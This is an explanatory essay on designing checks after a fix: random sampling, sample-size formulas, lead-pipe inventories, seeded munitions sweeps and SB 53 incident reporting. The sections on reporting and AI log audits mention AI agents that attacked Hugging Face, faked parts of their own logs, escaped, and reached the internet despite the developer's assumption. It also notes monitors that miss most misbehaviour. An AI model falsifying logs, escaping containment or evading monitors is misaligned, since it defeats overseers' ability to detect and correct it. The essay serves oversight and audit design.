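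They argue that the law wrongly requires a company to know that a model was deceptive and that the danger has grown before it has to report, when the purpose of a report is to help the state find that out. They would require reports of surprising events that reveal dangerous abilities or failed safeguards, even if nobody was hurt. The Office of Emergency Services answered criticism by saying that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". A lower threshold would produce more trivial reports, but a short notice takes little effort to write, and aviation regulators have long collected reports of near misses.

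The 15 days also start only when the developer discovers the incident. If the Hugging Face attack had been reportable, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report it, two weeks after the company told the public. So the law would not have sped up that disclosure, and it sets no deadline for discovering an attack.

When developers do report an incident, the state receives little detail and the public receives less. A report must give the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. CalMatters (2025) notes that people cannot obtain the reports through public-records requests, and that even the versions legislators see may omit what companies call trade secrets. Members of the public can submit reports through a confidential Cal OES website, but they can't report an escape they don't know about.

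*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, argues that the law has no systematic way to check whether companies comply. The chair of the legislative committee responsible for the law said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act's definition of a serious incident is broader than California's and includes serious harm to property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights. But it still depends on harm, so an agent's escape may not count if it causes no damage.

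Both laws could change. OpenAI, which had opposed earlier AI safety legislation in California, asked the state in August to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for behavior that could breach another company's security. In November, California proposed further safety standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

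California must publish its first annual summary of reported incidents by 1 January 2027. That summary could list none even if developers had caused a hundred incidents like the Hugging Face attack, if officials had judged every one to be below the reporting threshold.

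## How should a check after a fix be designed?

A report of zero incidents, like a clean retest, is only as informative as the search behind it. In many of the earlier cases, the error came from how people chose, before measuring, which places to include, who could opt out and what would count as a pass. Inspectors can avoid much of this error by making these choices in a fixed order, starting before the repair.

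### What to settle before the repair

In the town with 1,000 gardens, a first survey finds 60 of the 100 contaminated ones, and contractors then fail to clean one of the 60. The town should set the sampling frame before the contractors start, by listing all 1,000 gardens and keeping a dated copy. If it makes the list afterwards, gardens that were awkward to clean can be left off without anyone noticing.

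Inspectors then draw at random from the whole list, including the 940 gardens that nobody flagged. (EPA drew its 100 lots in Altadena at random, but only from lots that the Army Corps had cleared.) They can test likely trouble spots more heavily, provided they know every garden's selection probability. Suppose they test half of the treated gardens and a quarter of the others, 265 in all. On average they will find 0.5 contaminated gardens in the first group and 10 in the second. Each treated garden in the sample stands for 2 gardens and each of the others for 4, so the estimate is

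0.5 × 2 + 10 × 4 = 41

which is the true number.

Inspectors can use the results of the first survey to help set these probabilities, but should leave those results out of the estimate. EPA's *Multi-Agency Radiation Survey and Site Investigation Manual (MARSSIM)*, the US guide to checking radioactive sites, makes the final survey a separate step, after the surveys that located the contamination and after any cleanup. The worked example in an older edition, EPA's *MARSSIM, Revision 1* (2000), sets the limit for leftover cobalt-60 before the final survey begins.

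The town should also write down in advance what result would count as a failure and what it would then do. Otherwise it can keep sampling until it likes the answer. Suppose 5% of a site's units are hazardous and inspectors test 59 at random. The site has about a 5% chance of passing. If the contractor can ask for a new sample after every failure, the chance of passing within ten tries is about 40%. IPPC's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2016), an international standard for inspecting shipments of plants, calls it unacceptable to repeat a correctly drawn sample to get a different result.

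Finally, inspectors need to go back to owners who refuse, and publish how many never let them in.

### How many units to test

The 3/n rule can be turned round to give the number of tests needed. If a share p of the units is hazardous, inspectors have a 95% chance of finding at least one hazardous unit when (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that n random tests all miss, is 0.05. Solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

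For p = 5% the formula gives 58.4, so inspectors need 59 tests. For p = 1% it gives 298.1, so they need 299.

In a small population, fewer tests are enough, because inspectors don't test the same unit twice. If D of the N units are hazardous, the number needed is approximately

n ≈ (1 − 0.05^(1/D)) × (N − (D − 1)/2)

If 10 of 1,000 gardens are hazardous, a random sample must include 258 gardens to have a 95% chance of containing at least one hazardous garden, which matches the IPPC table. If only one garden among 100 is hazardous, the sample must include 95, so ruling out a single hazardous garden means testing nearly all of them.

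Inspectors need a larger sample when a test can miss hazards. If the test finds a hazard with probability d, they replace p with d × p in the first formula.

| Share of units that are hazardous | Large population | 1,000 units | Large population, d = 0.8 | Large population, d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 57 | 74 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 258 | 373 | 598 |

This correction assumes that inspectors are equally likely to miss any hazard. A larger sample doesn't help find hazards that the test can't detect at all. If the test can also give false alarms, a rule that allows no positives would fail many clean sites. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* describes a method by Cameron and Baldock that uses as its cut-off the largest number of positives still consistent with a prevalence below the chosen level.

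The choice of p matters more than the arithmetic. For a survey of African swine fever on Atauro Island in Timor-Leste, *Use of Field Based Loop Mediated Isothermal Amplification (LAMP) Technology* calculated that 29 samples from a population of 5,000 would be enough. The researchers had set p at 10%, so 29 clean samples would rule out 500 infected pigs but not 50. That may be reasonable for a disease that spreads quickly, but the same reasoning doesn't apply to lead pipes, which don't spread.

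### Lead pipes that nobody has identified

US water utilities must find out which of their service lines contain lead. EPA has acknowledged that more than 24 million lines are made of unknown material, according to the environmental group NRDC's *EPA Now Says There Aren't 9 Million Lead Pipes*. Most utilities have until the end of 2037 to identify theirs, and digging up every one would be expensive.

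EPA's *LCRI Service Line Inventories* (2026) lets a utility inspect a random sample of its service lines whose material is unknown. If none of the sampled lines is lead, the utility can record the rest as non-lead with approval from its regulator, usually the state.

Under Wisconsin DNR's *Guidance for Using Statistical Analysis to Evaluate Unknown Service Lines*, a utility with 15 to 1,499 unknown lines inspects 20% of them, and a utility with more inspects between 322 and 384. The state released the guidance in August 2026, according to EPIC's *LSL Policy Lowdown* (2026). The guidance suggests telling customers that the utility is "95% confident that fewer than 1%" of the unknown lines are lead. The table shows what each of four towns could conclude if its sample contained no lead lines.

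| Unknown lines | Lines inspected | Chance of finding no lead if 1% are lead | Most lead lines there could be, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 80% | 12 (12%) |
| 1,000 | 200 | 11% | 13 (1.3%) |
| 2,000 | 322 | 3% | 16 (0.8%) |
| 60,000 | 384 | 2% | About 460 (0.8%) |

The suggested wording is correct for the two larger towns but wrong for the two smaller ones. The IPPC standard warns about rules like Wisconsin's 20%, because when a fixed proportion is tested, the level of confidence varies with population size.

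The larger numbers seem to come from a different question. EPA Region 8's *Lead and Copper Rule Service Line Inventory and Replacement Policy* (2025), which covers Wyoming and tribal lands in the region, asks for enough inspections to give 95% confidence with a 5% margin of error. The usual formula for that, which assumes the worst case of a 50–50 split, gives

1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 384

When none of the 384 lines checked is lead, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 0.8% on the share of all lines that might be lead. This is tighter than the 5% limit a reader could infer.

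EPA Region 8 notes that this method doesn't show what any one household's pipe is made of, or how one area differs from the whole system. In the town with 60,000 lines, 460 households could have lead pipes after being told by letter that they don't. Wisconsin DNR recommends offering an inspection to anyone who asks, which helps those households more than a larger sample would.

In Wisconsin, if the sample contains even one lead line, the exercise ends and every uninspected line stays "unknown". The sample still gives a good estimate of how common lead lines are. One in 384 suggests about 156 among 60,000, with an upper limit of about 1.2%. But the utility wanted permission to record every address as "non-lead", and it now knows that some of those records would be false, though not which ones.

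EPA is less strict. After finding a lead line, a utility may divide its system into neighbourhoods, such as houses that one builder put up at the same time, and sample each separately. This is sensible if the utility draws a new random sample in each neighbourhood. If it instead draws a boundary around the lead lines it has found and declares the rest clean, it has used the same data to find the fault and to verify that there are no others. Separate samples also require many more inspections. Ten neighbourhoods of 2,000 lines each need 3,220 inspections in total, compared with 381 for a single system of 20,000 lines.

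Wisconsin also requires all lines classified by this method to return to unknown status if more than 1% of them turn out to be wrong. As worded, the rule counts discovered errors as a share of all the classified lines, not just those since dug up. Suppose a utility classifies 1,678 lines this way and repair crews later uncover 100 of them, 10 of which are lead. Those 10 errors are 10% of the uncovered lines but only 0.6% of all the classified lines, so the classification would stand.

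### Should inspectors target the old houses?

Wisconsin DNR tells utilities to choose service lines purely at random, and warns that picking by construction date or part of town can bias the data. Kentucky Division of Water's 2023 *Guidance for Using a Statistical Method to Complete a Service Line Inventory* tells utilities to group lines by building age, for example before 1940, and draw at random within each group. It also calls for the areas most likely to have lead to be "fully represented".

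The two rules differ less than they seem to, because Kentucky divides inspections among age groups in proportion to their number of connections. Suppose 100 of 1,000 unknown lines serve old houses, and the town has 5 lead lines. The table compares the two rules with a design neither state uses, in which inspectors deliberately test most of the old houses.

| Design | Old houses inspected | Newer houses inspected | Chance of missing all 5 if they are at old houses | Chance if they are at newer houses |
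|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | About 20 | About 180 | 33% | 33% |
| Kentucky | 20 | 180 | 32% | 33% |
| Mostly old houses | 80 | 120 | 0.02% | 49% |

If the town is right about where the lead pipes are, targeting the same 200 inspections makes a miss almost impossible. Targeting needn't bias the estimate, because each old house in the sample would count as 1.25 houses and each newer one as 7.5. Wisconsin's warning is justified when staff pick addresses by judgement, since nobody then knows each house's chance of being picked. Inspectors should never leave out the unlikely places, because the town may be wrong, and the last column shows what happens if it is.

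Kentucky is stricter about keeping data separate and doesn't let a utility count inspections made before it chose the statistical method towards the sample. Crews may have made those inspections because a pipe leaked or a customer complained. EPA gives the example of a fictional operator who has examined over 200 lines during repairs and never seen lead. It would let the utility record its lines as non-lead based on his signed statement, but only if a random inspection of 20% of them confirmed it.

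All of these rules handle refusals badly. When an owner refuses an inspection, the utility picks another line at random. EPA (2024) gives the same instruction for its separate check on lines already recorded as non-lead. This keeps the sample at its planned size, but the result describes only homes whose owners cooperate. The Kentucky Division of Water at least requires utilities to document refusals and decide in advance what counts as a reason to skip a site. Refusals should matter less in Wisconsin because the method applies only to the street side of the line, but this also means it can't rule out lead on the customer's side.

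The federal check also leaves out lead lines that the utility has already replaced. It therefore tests the places nobody flagged but not the repairs, and a check after a fix needs to test both.

### Hiding known items from the searchers

Blind seeding measures how much inspectors overlook, which random selection alone does not. Someone hides known items in the search area, without telling the searchers where, and counts how many they find. The share found estimates the chance that searchers will find a real item. Marked fish in a stream and faults planted in a program serve the same purpose. If a team finds 200 real shells and 98% of the seeds, about 4 shells probably remain, compared with about 133 if it finds only 60% of the seeds.

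*QA Seeding Challenges Encountered on RSC Projects*, by Kyle Lindsay of the US Army Corps of Engineers, describes a trial at a former rocket range near the Hawthorne depot in Nevada. Teams of 15 to 20 people with metal detectors swept the roughly 3,400-acre area for munitions on the surface, except for large parts of the mountains that were too steep. The project had placed 782 seeds (test items) on the surface, mostly to represent 40 mm grenades, the smallest munition expected there. The teams missed 8 seeds, a miss rate of 1.0% (95% interval about 0.4% to 2.0%).

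When a team missed a seed, the project left it in place, added two or three more, and had the team repeat its search of the whole block, 1,000 feet square, until it found them all. The project also told teams to walk more slowly, search around bushes and use string to keep their lines straight.

The seeds measured the quality of the whole sweep well, but each block had only about five. A team that found just 80% of items would still find all five about a third of the time, so some poorly swept blocks probably passed. ITRC's *Acquiring Geophysical Data*, a standard for this kind of work, requires teams to detect every validation seed, but a perfect score on a few seeds is limited evidence for the same reason. In Hawthorne's drone survey, for example, reviewers of the photographs found all 6 hidden dummy rockets, which is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 61%.

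Lindsay also puts the probability that munitions remain on the site at no more than 1.55%, after "making a few assumptions". That figure depends on how many munitions there were to begin with, whether they were as easy to find as the seeds, and what lies on the mountainsides too steep to search, which seeding alone can't establish. The teams found scrap but no live munitions, which is better evidence about the ground they covered.

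Another part of the project shows why a team should set the pass mark before it sees the results. For buried items, the usual standard required the survey to locate every seed to within 40 cm, but the project team allowed 75 cm. With the 40 cm limit, 47% of the seeds would have failed. Lindsay gives good reasons for the change, including the width of the sensor and the large size of most of the munitions, but he doesn't say whether the team made the change before or after seeing the results.

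### Auditing the logs of deployed AI

A developer could run the same kind of check on a corrected AI model by drawing conversations at random from all those in a given month, whether or not its monitoring had flagged them. If the model had 10 million conversations that month and the monitor flagged 10,000, the sampling frame would be all 10 million.

| | Conversations | Audited | Misbehaviour found | Estimated total |
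|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Not flagged | 9,990,000 | 9,000 | 9 | 9,990 |

More than three-quarters of the misbehaviour is in conversations the monitor did not flag, so a developer who audited only the flagged ones would miss it. The estimate for the unflagged group is rough, from about 4,600 to 19,000, because it is based on nine cases.

Privacy limits who can read the conversations. One solution is to have a second model grade them inside the company's systems and release only the totals. The developer can measure how much the grader misses by blind seeding, which means mixing in conversations with known misbehaviour without telling the grader which they are. If the grader catches 160 of 200 seeded conversations, its detection rate is 0.8, and the total of about 13,000 should be corrected to about 16,000, assuming no false alarms. The seeded conversations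 have to resemble real misbehaviour, or the grader will look better than it is.

Some users and business customers will not allow even that. The developer should then report what share of use the audit leaves out, and ask a random sample of those customers for permission instead of assuming they resemble everyone else. Auditors of agents also need records the agents cannot change, such as network traffic logged on a separate system, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face faked parts of their own logs.

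Developers have tried parts of this design. OpenAI has graded random samples of real conversations, but it ran that study itself. The two reviews by METR and Redwood Research were external, but neither was a random audit of all the company's logs. OpenAI's patches for the weaknesses they found were still unverified when the reviews were published.

Outside evaluators are most useful when they control the choices that the developer would otherwise make. They should draw the sample, choose the dates, attack the patches with methods the developer hasn't seen, and publish the result whatever it is. Even then, a random audit can't rule out rare disasters. Showing that something happens in fewer than one conversation in a million would take auditing 3 million conversations and finding no instance of it.

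### When more cleanup is the better buy

A check removes almost no hazard by itself. In a town where 50 of 1,000 gardens are contaminated, testing 59 gardens at random will find about 3 of the contaminated ones. The tests are worth paying for only if some possible result would change what the town does next.

Testing soil usually costs much less than cleaning it. EPA's work in Omaha has cost about $19,500 for each yard cleaned. If we assume, for illustration, that a soil test costs $500, 299 tests would cost about as much as cleaning eight yards, and they could show whether hundreds more need cleaning. Lindsay lists the costs of seeding at Hawthorne, which included more than 1,400 small metal items, a database and extra paperwork, and insists that projects need seeding anyway. He was promoting the method, but the expense seems justified given the harm a missed live shell could do.

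With pipes, however, replacing every line without looking first can be cheaper. Suppose digging down to look at a line costs $2,000 and replacing it costs $10,000. If a fraction q of the lines is lead, looking first and replacing only the lead ones costs an average of $2,000 + $10,000q per line. Replacing every line costs less once q is above 80%, which might be true of one old street but not of a whole city.

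Developers should take easy precautions before measuring the risk. For example, a developer who can cut an agent off from the internet without harming its work should do that before estimating how often it would escape. The developer would still need to test the barrier, because OpenAI had assumed in its September safety case that its model could not reach the live internet.
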